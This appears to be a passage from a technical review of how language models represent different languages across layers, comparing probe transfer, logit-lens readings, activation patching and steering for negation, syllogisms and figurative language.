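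Ramos Fernandez also continued the retraining for up to 1,000 passes. This changed the probes considerably, most of all in the early layers. They then did well on the new language but worse on their original one, and this loss was smallest in the middle layers and about equally large in the early and late ones. He points out that absence alone doesn't explain this, because late layers encode entailment strongly in all four languages and still lose about as much as the early layers.

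This could mean that the encodings differ in direction between languages in the first and last layers. But a probe with thousands of weights and only 4,439 training examples may also drift because many different weight vectors fit the data. Retraining an English probe on new English sentence pairs would show how much drift to expect when the language stays the same.

### Late layers and the output language

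In the last layers, probes trained and tested on the same language score at least 0.82 on entailment in both models, so missing information is unlikely to be why English-trained probes fail on entailment there. This leaves open why the languages separate again after the middle layers.

Tezuka and Inoue plotted last-token activations for 1,000 questions in each of five languages. In Llama-3-8B, the languages form separate clusters in the first layers, move closer together in the middle layers and separate again at the end. Dutch and Italian stay close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean don't fully merge with it even in the middle. They then searched layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move activations towards the average for one language. Most of the top 1,000 are in the last layer.

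The neurons that contribute most to returning representations to separate clusters respond to specific languages. Tezuka and Inoue measured the association between a neuron's activation and the input language on a scale from 0 to 1, where values above 0.25 count as moderately strong. For the top 100 neurons, the association was 0.40 in Japanese, 0.33 in Korean, 0.27 in Dutch and 0.19 in Italian. They also report that switching off such neurons considerably inhibits the return to separate clusters.

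A neuron that has the same activation on every Japanese text adds the same vector each time, which creates an offset. Tezuka and Inoue describe the movement as a parallel shift. But their method was bound to find shifts, because it selects neurons for moving activations towards an average. A neuron that changed the direction in which Japanese encodes a property, without moving the average, would get a low score. They also left out the attention blocks, which could move activations in other ways.

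Offsets alone can't explain the decline in transfer in the last layers. The decline also appears in Civelli and colleagues' difficulty probes, which they scored by Spearman's correlation, and adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change that score. Some of the difference between languages in these layers must therefore be in direction or in how noisy the encoding is.

Wang and colleagues collected 2,619 facts in 17 languages and prompted Llama-2-7B and BLOOM-560M with questions such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the correct answer in the prompt's language and in English. Both answers rose in rank through the middle layers. In the last layers, starting at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2 and layer 19 of 24 in BLOOM (relative depths of 0.88 and 0.79), the English answer dropped in rank while the answer in the prompt's language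 kept rising.

The lens works badly on BLOOM, but Wang and colleagues also compared the activations for the same fact in two languages without decoding them into words. Their cosine similarity averaged around 0.8 in the middle layers and dropped in the layers where the rankings diverged. Activations for different facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, became less similar in much earlier layers. This suggests that the model works out the answer in a form shared across languages and converts it to the output language only at the end.

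The conversion can go wrong. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama-2 had "Ottawa" in its intermediate layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Wang and colleagues identify these failures as the main reason a model gets a fact right in English and wrong in another language. When they bypassed the final layers with a linear shortcut, accuracy and consistency between languages improved. The right answer was apparently available before the last layers and lost in them, so languages may share information in earlier layers even when transfer fails at the end of the network.

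The switch to the output language may come too late to explain the whole decline in transfer. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, English-trained probes for maths difficulty transfer best about halfway through the network, and transfer declines from there. In Llama-2, which also has 32 layers, the switch starts only at layer 28, and the neurons that Tezuka and Inoue found are concentrated in the final layer of Llama-3. If the models are comparable, something else must cause the decline between the middle and the last few layers. The model may gradually turn a general estimate into features specific to its coming answer, which would fit Civelli and colleagues' idea of a later refinement for each language.

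Output words may have a more direct effect on the entailment probes. Ramos Fernandez asked the models to answer with a single word in the language of the prompt. Near the end of the network, the difference between "follows" and "unrelated" could therefore lie partly along the difference between the output vectors for "entailment" and "neutral" in English, and between those for 含意 and 中立 in Japanese. An English probe would then depend partly on English words that the model isn't asked to produce for Japanese prompts. Two of the three labels are similar in Spanish and Dutch (*implicación* and *implicatie*, *neutral* and *neutraal*), which may help explain why probes trained on those languages held up better in Olmo's last third.

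This can't fully explain the Japanese results. Olmo's answers in Japanese had an F1 of 0.17, worse than always choosing the most common label, while a Japanese probe at the last layer scored 0.82. The probe must have been using something other than the answer the model was about to give. Repeating the experiment with the same answer symbols in every language, such as A, B and C, would show how much of the failure in the last layers comes from the label words.

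Training can also reduce the failures in the last layers. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to translate questions from Khmer to Thai or from Lao to English, using data that didn't indicate which questions were answerable. Probe performance in the upper layers rose by more than 10%, including for languages outside the translated pair. Training on translation between a few languages seems to make the late-layer activations of many languages more alike.

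### Truth probes that fail within English

Some of the failures blamed on language may have other causes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer on simple English statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on other English statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes separated true from false simple statements almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

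A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would give "Paris is in France" a high score and "Paris is not in Australia" a low one, although both are true.

Poulis and colleagues explain the change with two directions. Along the general direction g, true and false statements differ in the same way whether or not they are negated. Along the polarity direction p, the difference reverses under negation. Ignoring everything else, the activation of a statement is

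h = t(a·g + n·b·p)

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and a and b set the strength of each part. If g and p are perpendicular unit vectors, the difference of means for affirmative statements lies along a·g + b·p. Using it to score a negated statement gives

(a·g + b·p) · h = t(a² − b²)

The probe works if a² is larger than b² and inverts if a² is smaller. At layer 7, the polarity direction explains about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%, so the probe should invert. At layer 12, each explains about 33%, so the probe should be near chance. By the middle layers, the general direction explains the larger share.

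This failure comes from a large rotation between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. An offset can't produce it, because AUROC ignores offsets. The values for layer 7 give a cosine of (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58 between the two directions, or an angle of 126 degrees. That is wider than any of the angles between languages that Said and Shock measured at layer 19 of Gemma 4 31B for their contrast between African and Western names.

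A low transfer score in the early layers therefore doesn't show that two languages have separate representations, since two kinds of English sentence can differ even more. Early probes may rely on features that stop working whenever the form of a sentence changes, as it does in translation. On harder tasks, early probes can also fail because those layers don't yet contain the information they need. When the statements required counting over five or more cities or doing arithmetic, the probes began to separate true from false only in much later layers, even in English.

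Language also contributes to the failure, separately from sentence form. Mean shifting between languages recovered 22 points at layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, and that part of the failure has a different geometry from the inversion on negated statements. To measure both effects, researchers could test the same English probe at every layer on reworded English statements, translations, and translations after mean shifting. If the probe fails on the reworded English at the same early layers as on the shifted translations, the remaining failure there comes from sentence form.

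In the late layers, by contrast, the English truth directions for simple factual statements are similar from one layer to the next. Poulis and colleagues take this to mean that the model settles on a stable representation of truth. If English-trained truth probes still work on other English statements through the last layer but fail on translations in these late layers, the late drop is more likely than the early one to be caused by language.

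## Whether probe transfer peaks where the logit lens shows English

If the middle layers turn other languages into something close to English, English-trained probes should transfer best at roughly the layers where the logit lens decodes English words. The studies described so far don't measure probe transfer and logit lens output on the same texts, so the comparison has to combine different experiments. A probe and the lens can also give different results for the same activation, which the comparison has to take into account.

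### What the lens misses

The lens multiplies every activation by the same output matrix W, whereas a probe learns the weights w that best separate its training examples. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes this as a trade-off. The lens isn't trained, so it can't learn incidental cues as a probe can, but it measures only how well an activation lines up with one particular projection. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information that later layers use may never appear among the lens's top-ranked tokens.

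Suppose an activation has four coordinates. The first raises the logit of an English word, the second raises the logit of its Thai translation, and the other two affect neither. In English, the third coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If Thai statements lie at (0, 0, ±1, 0), the lens gives both words the same probability, but the English probe classifies every Thai statement correctly. If they lie at (3, 0, 0, ±1) instead, the lens makes the English word about 20 times as probable as the Thai one (e³ ≈ 20), but the English probe can't separate true Thai statements from false ones, because they differ only in the fourth coordinate.

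Adding a constant vector c to every activation also affects the logit lens and a probe differently. Ignoring the normalisation step, it changes the logits by Wc, which may be enough to replace Thai words with English ones. The probe's AUROC stays the same, as explained in the first section. The logit lens output could therefore switch from Thai to English words between two layers while an English probe ranks Thai statements equally well at both.

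Some of the English may come from the lens itself. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens has a bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Averaged over many texts, it favours different tokens from those the model predicts. If the tokens it favours include English ones, it will show too much English whatever the text.

The tuned lens reduces this bias by learning a matrix and a constant for each layer that bring the early predictions as close as possible to the final ones. But it isn't much help in looking for English because, as Wendler and colleagues point out, when the final answer is Chinese, this trains the lens to turn an English intermediate state into a Chinese word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same criticism more generally and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the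 plain lens does.

### Three readings of the same activations

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three ways of estimating which language an intermediate activation belongs to. For the plain lens and the tuned lens, they decoded short continuations from each layer and ran a language-identification program on them. The third method uses a Gaussian mixture model to classify the activations directly, without decoding words. The model represents each language's activations at a layer as a cloud with its own centre and spread, then estimates which cloud a new activation comes from.

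They applied the plain lens, the tuned lens and the mixture model to questions from a multilingual test. In Llama-3.1, between relative depths of 0.50 and 0.75, the plain lens still gave English a high probability, while the mixture model already gave the question's language a higher probability. The tuned lens also generally shifted probability towards the question's language, perhaps because its training biases it towards the final output. In Apertus, one of the most multilingual models they tested, the plain lens and the mixture model gave more similar results, both assigning English a low probability.

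A Turkish question's activation can therefore cluster with other Turkish activations and still decode into English words. It can also be close to the English activations, since in thousands of coordinates a small but consistent offset is enough to identify a language. An English-trained probe could work well on such activations if the offset has little component along w and Turkish encodes the property in the same direction as English.

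The amount of English also depends on how researchers count it. English got much more probability under the plain lens in these free continuations than when Bayazit and colleagues counted only translations of a known answer. A layer that "shows English" in one study might not in another.

### Which results would favour each view

Finding a transfer peak and English words at the same layer of one model doesn't separate the views, since a shared concept space that leans slightly towards English predicts the same thing. Other combinations would be more informative:

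| Where transfer peaks | View it favours |
|---|---|
| In the layers with English words, and the two move together from model to model | Middle layers work close to English |
| In layers where the lens shows the question's own language, or a mixture of languages | One representation for all languages |
| Inside the English layers for one property and outside them for another, in the same model | No fixed middle window |
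| In layers where the lens shows no plausible words | None of them |

The last combination may be common. The lens showed almost nothing in the first half of Llama-2, and Civelli and colleagues found all four transfer peaks for maths difficulty in the first half of the network. If the lens behaves similarly in their models, the probes transfer best just before the lens becomes usable. Activations in those layers could still resemble English ones in coordinates that W doesn't translate into words.

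If English-trained probes transfer best at the layers where the logit lens shows English, then a model trained mainly on another language would follow the same pattern with that language. In LLM-jp, for instance, Japanese-trained probes should transfer best at the layers where the lens shows Japanese words.

### When language and content reach the last token

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to find the layers at which the language and the content of an answer become available. Their main model was gemma-3-4b-pt, a 34-layer base model (one not trained to follow instructions). They looked for sentences that the model translates well between one pair of languages, such as from Hindi into English, but badly between another, such as from Kashmiri into Chinese. Each prompt contained five example translations and a new sentence, and ended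 with the name of the target language and a colon.

They changed the activation at that final colon in the badly translated prompt, one layer at a time, and let the model write its translation. They compared four kinds of patch:

- The matched patch is the activation from the well-translated prompt for the same sentence.
- The shuffled patch is the activation from a well-translated prompt for a different sentence.
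- The mean patch is the average over all the well-translated prompts, rescaled to a normal length.
- The mean-difference patch is the average for the well-translated prompts minus the average for the badly translated ones. It is added to the existing activation instead of replacing it.

Only the matched patch carries the content of the particular sentence, so an effect that all four share must have another source.

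In six pairs of translation directions, the well-translated prompt asked for English and the badly translated one for another language. Patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, all four patches began to make the model write English. Qian and Scherrer measured this with chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap in characters and words with a reference translation. Against the English reference, the gain from the matched patch rose from 8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16, and the gain from the shuffled patch rose from 7.8 to 28.5. A patch from an unrelated sentence worked equally well because it changed only the output language, and the model could still use the earlier tokens to find the sentence it had to translate.

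The mean-difference patch gained 29.4 points at layer 16, so adding one constant vector was enough to switch the output to English. This language signal therefore behaves like an offset, which, as argued above, can change the output language without affecting how an English probe ranks examples.

Content appeared one layer later, at layer 17. To isolate it, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs in which both prompts asked for the same language, so that a patch could improve a translation only by supplying content. At layer 17, the matched patch raised the score by 1.8 points and the shuffled patch lowered it by 2.4, a gap of 4.2 points, compared with only 0.4 at layer 16. For the English-target pairs, they also removed the sentence-specific components from the matched patches. This improved the results at layer 16 but worsened them from layer 17 onwards, as expected if the patches carry usable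 content only from layer 17.

The same layer stood out on the Belebele reading test, where accuracy with matched patches jumped from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Accuracy with shuffled patches stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the jump may reflect the answer letter alone, as in Ravisankar and colleagues' Italian test, because a shuffled patch usually differs in both letter and content.

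For other output languages, such as Chinese and Russian, the switch mostly came at layers 22 to 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first expresses English as a default, then the content, and settles on the output language around layer 24. The layer 24 figure is the least certain because it comes from two pairs of closely related target languages (Nynorsk and Swedish, Ukrainian and Russian), where the patch changed the language of at most 12% and 8% of outputs, respectively.

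These layers are also specific to the final token. Qian and Scherrer note that patching shows when information is available at that token, which may be long after the model has computed it elsewhere. So finding English at an earlier layer than content doesn't mean that the model selects a language before it has computed the sentence's meaning.

### Whether English is really a default

The patching results suggest that by layer 16, the final token carries a signal that distinguishes English from other output languages, while the distinctions among most of those languages come later. They don't by themselves establish that English is a default. If every prompt passed through the same English state at that layer, replacing one prompt's state with another's would make little difference, because the model would still find the requested language in the prompt and write in it. But patches from prompts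 that asked for English changed the output language in 68% to 94% of cases, so those prompts' activations must already have differed from the others'.

The logit lens provides more direct evidence for a default. Qian and Scherrer applied it to the same final token and added up the probabilities of English function words, such as articles and prepositions. In translations from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, this sum was 0.012 at layer 16, peaked at 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The total probability of Latin-alphabet tokens rose from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.94 at layer 19. In translations from English into Russian, the total for Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

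But the English words may have come from the source text, as with Aya's translations from English into Chinese, and the five sample translations in each prompt also contained English.

The high probability of function words is also surprising, because Schut and colleagues rarely found English versions of them in Llama and Aya. Gemma may differ, or the English source may explain the high probability. The lens also reads the prediction for the first word of the translation, which is often an article or preposition.

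Patching shows the English signal in use several layers before it appears strongest in the logit lens. Patches could switch the output to English from layer 16 (relative depth 0.47), but English function words were most probable in the lens at layer 22 (0.65). The two measurements come from different prompts, since the patches came from prompts that asked for English and the lens results from one that asked for Nynorsk. Even so, it seems risky to compare a probe's peak with the lens peak as if the lens showed exactly where the English signal arises.

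### The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B

Qian and Scherrer repeated the patching on Llama-3.1-8B. Xiao and colleagues give no layer number for the transfer peak of their false-premise probes in this model, but Civelli and colleagues give one for difficulty, which can go beside the results on language and content:

| Layer (of 32) | Relative depth | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.41 | Patches switch the output to English | Qian and Scherrer |
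| 14 | 0.44 | Patches begin to carry content | Qian and Scherrer |
| 14 | 0.44 | English activations begin to repair wrong Italian answers | Ravisankar and colleagues |
| 15.7 | 0.49 | Difficulty probes transfer best | Civelli and colleagues |
| 16 to 24 | 0.50 to 0.75 | The plain lens decodes a lot of English | Bayazit and colleagues |
| 24 | 0.75 | Patches begin to determine which other language the model writes | Qian and Scherrer |
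| 30.1 | 0.94 | Same-language difficulty probes do best | Civelli and colleagues |

The transfer peak falls about two layers after content becomes available and well before the model settles on another output language. This is consistent with the view that middle layers work close to English, but it is weak evidence for it. Layers 13 to 23 make up about a third of the network, and if transfer peaks tend to fall anywhere in the middle half (layers 9 to 24), about two thirds of them would land in that range by chance.

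Transfer starts to fall at around layer 16, at the start of the range where Bayazit and colleagues found English and eight layers before the output language is settled. This is a mild problem for the view that resemblance to English makes transfer work, because transfer should then stay high for as long as English is prominent. If the lens lagged behind patching by about six layers in Llama, as it did in Gemma, the English words would be most probable near layer 19, after transfer has peaked. This estimate is rough because the lag was measured for only one translation direction in Gemma.

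The peak in probe transfer may depend more on content than on English. The difficulty probes do best shortly after the last token starts to carry content in the translation and reading tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that English truth probes in the instruction-tuned version of this model work on both plain and negated statements only from the middle layers onward. English probes therefore become less dependent on wording at about the same depth, even when tested only in English.

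The experiments differ in ways that could easily move any of these figures by a few layers:

- **Model.** Qian and Scherrer used the base model, while Civelli and colleagues used the instruction-tuned one.
- **Prompt.** The translation prompts name an output language just before the token that the researchers patched. The difficulty probes read the end of a maths problem in chat format, where nothing explicitly requests a language.
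- **Task.** Patching tests what changes the text that the model writes, whereas the probes read a property of the text that it has received.
- **Measure.** Qian and Scherrer report where an effect starts, and Civelli and colleagues report where a correlation is highest. In Llama, the English effect also builds up gradually over layers 10 to 13, so even its starting point is less sharp than in Gemma.
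- **Languages.** The difficulty peak averages over transfer between all 21 languages, including many pairs without English.

A better test would apply both the logit lens and an English-trained probe to the same last-token activations, using one model and one set of Thai questions. If, within a layer, the probe were more accurate on questions where the lens gives English more probability, that would be much better evidence that transfer depends on English than finding that the two peak at similar layers. The researchers would need to compare questions with similar topics and wording, because English names in a Thai question might raise both the probe's accuracy and the probability the lens gives to English.

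### Transfer in the Qwen models

Qwen models are a useful contrast because a large share of their training text is Chinese, though the evidence is spread over four versions. Zhang and colleagues found no English words in Qwen1.5 with the logit lens, whereas Qian and Scherrer found that patches switch Qwen3.5-9B's output to English from layer 18 of 32. Content followed at layer 19 and the final language at layer 28.

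These two results are compatible. Besides the difference between versions, Zhang and colleagues looked for English words in intermediate predictions, while Qian and Scherrer tested whether an activation from a prompt that asked for English changes the output. A model could carry a signal that specifies which language to write in without predicting English words when it is going to answer in Japanese. Zhang and colleagues report their result in a single sentence without a figure, and warn that tokens shared between languages can distort the measurement.

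*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the logit lens to Qwen3 on science, maths and programming questions. The researchers checked the decoded tokens by hand and found many Chinese ones. They could count tokens only as English or non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, and they treat the lens results as suggestive evidence. If Qwen models have a pivot language, it may be Chinese, or a mixture of Chinese and English.

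| Model | Best relative depth for probe transfer | Evidence on the internal language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | No result | No English under the lens (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 for false premises (Xiao and colleagues) | The lens favours the question's own language over English (Lim and colleagues) |
| Qwen3 | 0.24 or 0.36 for difficulty (Civelli and colleagues), 0.64 to 0.72 for prompt injection (*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*) | Many Chinese tokens under the lens (*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*) |
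| Qwen3.5-9B | No result | Patches switch the output to English from 0.56 (Qian and Scherrer) |

Qwen2.5-7B is the only version with both a transfer peak and a logit-lens comparison between English and the question's language. False-premise probes transfer well in this model even though the lens favours the question's language over English in the middle layers. This is the second combination in the earlier table, so it is evidence for a shared representation that isn't particularly English. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the lens results come from the answer options of multiple-choice questions and don't include a comparison with Chinese. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Qwen may use both English and Chinese as anchor languages.

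Qwen3-8B comes closer to the third combination. Its difficulty probes transfer best at around layer 9 or 13 of 36, depending on the version of the paper. Its prompt-injection probes transfer best at layers 23 to 26, both from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English. A single stretch of layers where the logit lens shows English or Chinese could explain both peaks only if it ran from at least layer 13 to layer 23. If Qwen3-8B's English signal began at the same relative depth as in Qwen3.5-9B, it would start at about layer 20, after the difficulty peak but before the prompt-injection peak.

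Some of the distance between the two peaks could come from how the researchers tested for prompt injection. Agents that receive the same task in English and Chinese don't always take the same steps. At about 12% of 23,654 matched decision points, one agent had encountered the malicious instructions and the other hadn't, so the transfer scores depend on the agents' behaviour as well as on language. Still, this seems unlikely to shift a peak by ten layers or more.

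In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between activations for English sentences with and without "not". Adding or subtracting this vector reversed the meaning of translations from French, Vietnamese and Chinese at least 88% of the time. They tried only layers between 10% and 55% of the way through each model. The layer they chose in Qwen3.5-9B must therefore come before layer 18, where patches begin to switch the output to English. This suggests that an English direction can work in other languages before the English signal appears at the last token.

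However, Nguyen and colleagues changed the activations of the words in the source sentence, while Qian and Scherrer changed only those at the end of the prompt. The source words could already have an English-like representation at a layer where the last token doesn't yet carry a language signal. Applying the logit lens to the source words of these French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences would show whether English appears there at an earlier layer than at the last token.

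## Whether steering directions transfer at the same depth as probes

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so steering is a more direct test of whether the model uses the same representations across languages. If the middle layers compute with shared representations, English steering directions should work best on other languages there too. But steering doesn't depend only on how the model represents the languages at one layer.

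### Readable and effective directions

Suppose that the layers above layer ℓ turn an activation h into a score F(h), such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. Adding a small vector γv changes the score by about

F(h + γv) − F(h) ≈ γ (g · v)

where g is the gradient of F, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A probe's success depends only on the activations at layer ℓ. The success of steering depends on g, and therefore on what the later layers do with those activations.

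Suppose true English statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), and the later layers use only the first coordinate, so that g = (1, 0). A probe on the second coordinate classifies every statement correctly, but steering along that coordinate has no effect on the model's output. Steering with the difference of means, (2, 2), works because it changes the first coordinate. Now suppose true statements in another language lie at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). The English probe misclassifies all of them, but the English difference of means steers the model as well as it does in English.

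Steering also needs enough later layers to act on the change. An earlier token's activation can influence the next word only through attention in the layers above. Changing the activations of a question's earlier tokens after the final layer therefore has no effect on the answer, however similar the languages are at that layer. A late drop in cross-language steering is weak evidence that the languages differ there, unless steering within one language still works at the same layer.

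Because offsets cancel in the difference of means, steering results are easier to compare with a probe's AUROC than with its accuracy.

### Negation in six models

In the study of "not" from the previous section, Nguyen and colleagues used both probes and steering. They computed a separate steering direction for English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, each from 150 pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They applied the direction at every token of the sentence to be translated. They counted a trial as a success if the translation gained or lost its negation, was in the right language and otherwise stayed close to the expected wording.

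They chose one layer per model by its results on English sentences:

| Model | Layers | Best layer for steering | Relative depth | Success when adding / removing negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 8 | 0.31 | 92% / 83% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 10 | 0.29 | 99% / 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 17 | 0.35 | 100% / 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 13 | 0.36 | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9 | 0.28 | 98% / 97% |
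| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 10 | 0.31 | 96% / 92% |

All six layers are in the first 40% of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering works best at layer 10, while probes for maths difficulty transfer best at about layer 16. Steering success generally rose and then fell within the layers searched, so a later peak seems unlikely.

Same-language probes reached their best accuracy over a much wider range of layers than steering did. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that being able to decode a property doesn't mean being able to control it. One likely reason for the difference is that once a verb's activation contains information about the word "not", a probe can detect that information at later layers even if the model no longer uses it there.

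Steering the source words probably stops working in later layers because the sentence's content has already reached the last token. Steering worked best at layer 10 in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and layer 9 in Qwen3.5-9B. In Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments, content reached the last token several layers later, at layers 17, 14 and 19 respectively. If so, the best layer for steering depends on when information moves between tokens, which need not be where languages are most alike.

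The directions transferred well at the chosen layers. Averaged over pairs of different languages, success ranged from about 80% to 95% across the six models, both for adding and for removing negation. Random vectors of the same length never added a negation in the typical run and removed one at most 8% of the time. Transfer was weak for some pairs. In Llama, subtracting the French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences and 49% of Chinese ones.

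The study also compared steering within and across languages at each layer, holding the strength constant. The two success rates rose and fell together. So if cross-language steering peaks at a certain layer, that may only be because steering of any kind works best there. The peak doesn't show that the languages share more there than at other layers.

Steering can also transfer well before the middle of the network. Nguyen and colleagues used only English data to select one sparse autoencoder feature at layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B (relative depth 0.12). A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Adding or subtracting the feature's vector succeeded at least 91% of the time in all four languages, and at least 87% of the time in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. The feature responds mainly to the negation words themselves, so this model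 already represents "not" and its equivalents in a shared way near the input. A property that takes more processing, such as whether a premise is false, may not be represented so early.

How well steering appears to work at each layer also depends on the steering strength. At layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B, the ordinary English direction added negation in 9% of cases at a strength of 2, 97% at 4 and 67% at 6. Someone who tested only a strength of 2 would have concluded that layer 4 was too early.

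Similarity between directions is an unreliable guide to their effects. In Gemma-3-4B, the negation directions of different languages had an average cosine of 0.96, but a single coordinate, about 2,000 times larger than the median one, accounted for most of it. Setting that coordinate to zero lowered the average cosine to 0.64 but changed the steering results by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

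A cosine of 0.64 can still be enough for good transfer. If two directions are equally long, adding one at strength 4 moves the activation along the other as much as adding that other direction at strength 4 × 0.64 ≈ 2.6, which is within the range that often worked. Strong steering can therefore succeed even when the direction differs considerably between languages, so its success doesn't rule out such a difference.

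Most of these experiments varied only the input language. The French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences were translated into English, and the English ones into Vietnamese, so the results provide little evidence about steering in the late layers that convert an answer into different output languages.

### Syllogisms

In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models judge syllogisms by their logic instead of by how plausible the conclusion sounds. They fitted all their methods on English and tested them on English and nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

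In the simplest method, an English-trained probe first classifies a syllogism as valid or invalid. The activation then moves towards C, the average activation for English syllogisms of that class that the model judged correctly:

h′ = h + α(C − h)

Maraia and colleagues set α to 1, so h′ equals C and steering replaces the original activation with one of two averages. The probe's output determines which average is used, so the experiment largely tests whether the probe transfers. The table shows results averaged over the nine other languages.

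| Model | Layers steered | Relative depth | Accuracy of the English probe | Model accuracy before / after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17–19 of 28 | 0.61–0.68 | 87% | 65% / 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25–30 of 42 | 0.60–0.71 | 92% | 67% / 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 11–17 of 32 | 0.34–0.53 | 81% | 60% / 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12–16 of 32 | 0.38–0.50 | 83% | 58% / 77% |

The "up to +36%" in the abstract is a relative gain, equal to 21 percentage points in Llama, averaged over all ten languages. Two other models gained less. Gains also varied by language. In Qwen, accuracy rose from 65% to 91% in Spanish but only from 63% to 68% in Swahili, and in Mistral it fell from 59% to 50% in Telugu.

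When the probe was right, all four steered models in the table answered correctly at least about 97% of the time. So the later layers can use an average taken from English while processing another language, much as they used English activations when Ravisankar and colleagues repaired wrong answers. The English probe is the weak point, as Maraia and colleagues acknowledge.

More complex transformations didn't always transfer. The researchers trained networks to turn the activation for a concrete syllogism into the activation for the same syllogism with letters in place of its nouns. In Mistral, one network led to correct answers in 92% of English cases where the probe was right, but in only 48% of cases in other languages. A linear map did worse in English (82%) but better in other languages (76%). The more flexible network may have learned details specific to English.

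None of these results show at which depth steering transfers best. Maraia and colleagues chose each block of layers in advance, by probing for where validity was most distinct, and didn't compare it with steering at other layers. The main text places the target layer in the final third of the network, but the blocks in the table all start earlier, and those for Mistral and Llama are around the middle.

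### Figurative language

Metaphors and idioms may be a hard case for transfer, because their wording is often specific to a language. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) tested metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Liu, Zhan and colleagues subtracted the average activation of literal image captions from that of figurative texts in the same language. They then added the resulting direction while a model continued a literal caption in another language, with no instruction to write figuratively. Another language model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

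Across 408 combinations of model, category, source language and target language, steering raised the average rate of the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The rate rose by a statistically significant amount in 233 combinations and fell by one in 6. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and only 1.0 for sarcasm. When the results were averaged for each pair of model and target language, the rate was higher with cross-language steering than without steering in 23 of 24 pairs. The exception was Bengali in Qwen3-8B, where the rate fell from 1.1% to 0.6%.

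Liu and colleagues chose layer 14 in Qwen3-8B, 35 in Qwen3-32B, 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and 19 in Ministral-3-8B. They used validation data to pick each layer from only three candidates, at relative depths of 0.40, 0.47 and 0.55. That range is too narrow to show whether steering works best in the middle layers. In three of the four models, the chosen layer was at one end of the range, so a better one may lie outside it.

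The study gives better evidence that languages share a direction at these depths. For each language, Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from all the other languages. They also removed the part of the language's own direction that lay along this average, leaving a remainder. In English text from Qwen3-8B, the average produced the intended figure 29.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the full English direction and 8.6% for the remainder. Across all models and languages, the average matched or beat the language's own direction in 15 of 24 cases, and the remainder did worse than the full direction in all 24.

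Averaging can help simply by reducing noise. Suppose that the direction estimated in language k is

v(k) = s + e(k)

where s is a shared direction of length 1 and e(k) is a perpendicular deviation of length r, unrelated to those of the other languages. The cosine between one language's direction and s is 1/√(1 + r²), and for the average of n languages it is 1/√(1 + r²/n). With r = 1 and n = 5, these are 0.71 and 0.91. An average of foreign directions can then steer English better than the English one does, even if nothing is wrong with the English data except noise.

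The directions may capture something the languages share besides figurative language. Image captions are plain descriptions, while the figurative examples come from other sources, including tweets, so the directions may partly encode a move away from caption style. In tests on English and Chinese, averaged directions from other figurative categories also raised the rate of the intended category. But the average gains remained positive when Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal examples from the figurative datasets, so caption style can't fully explain the gains.

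Schut and colleagues found that English steering directions generally worked best, but here English wasn't the best source language in any of the four models. In the three categories available for every language, Bengali directions raised the rate in Qwen3-8B by an average of 22.6 points, and English ones by 7.2. Each average leaves out the source language as a target, which favors Bengali because hardly any direction works in Bengali, while steering works well in English. Judging by the average gain for each target language, this explains about 4 points of the 15-point gap. Differences between the source datasets could explain some of the rest.

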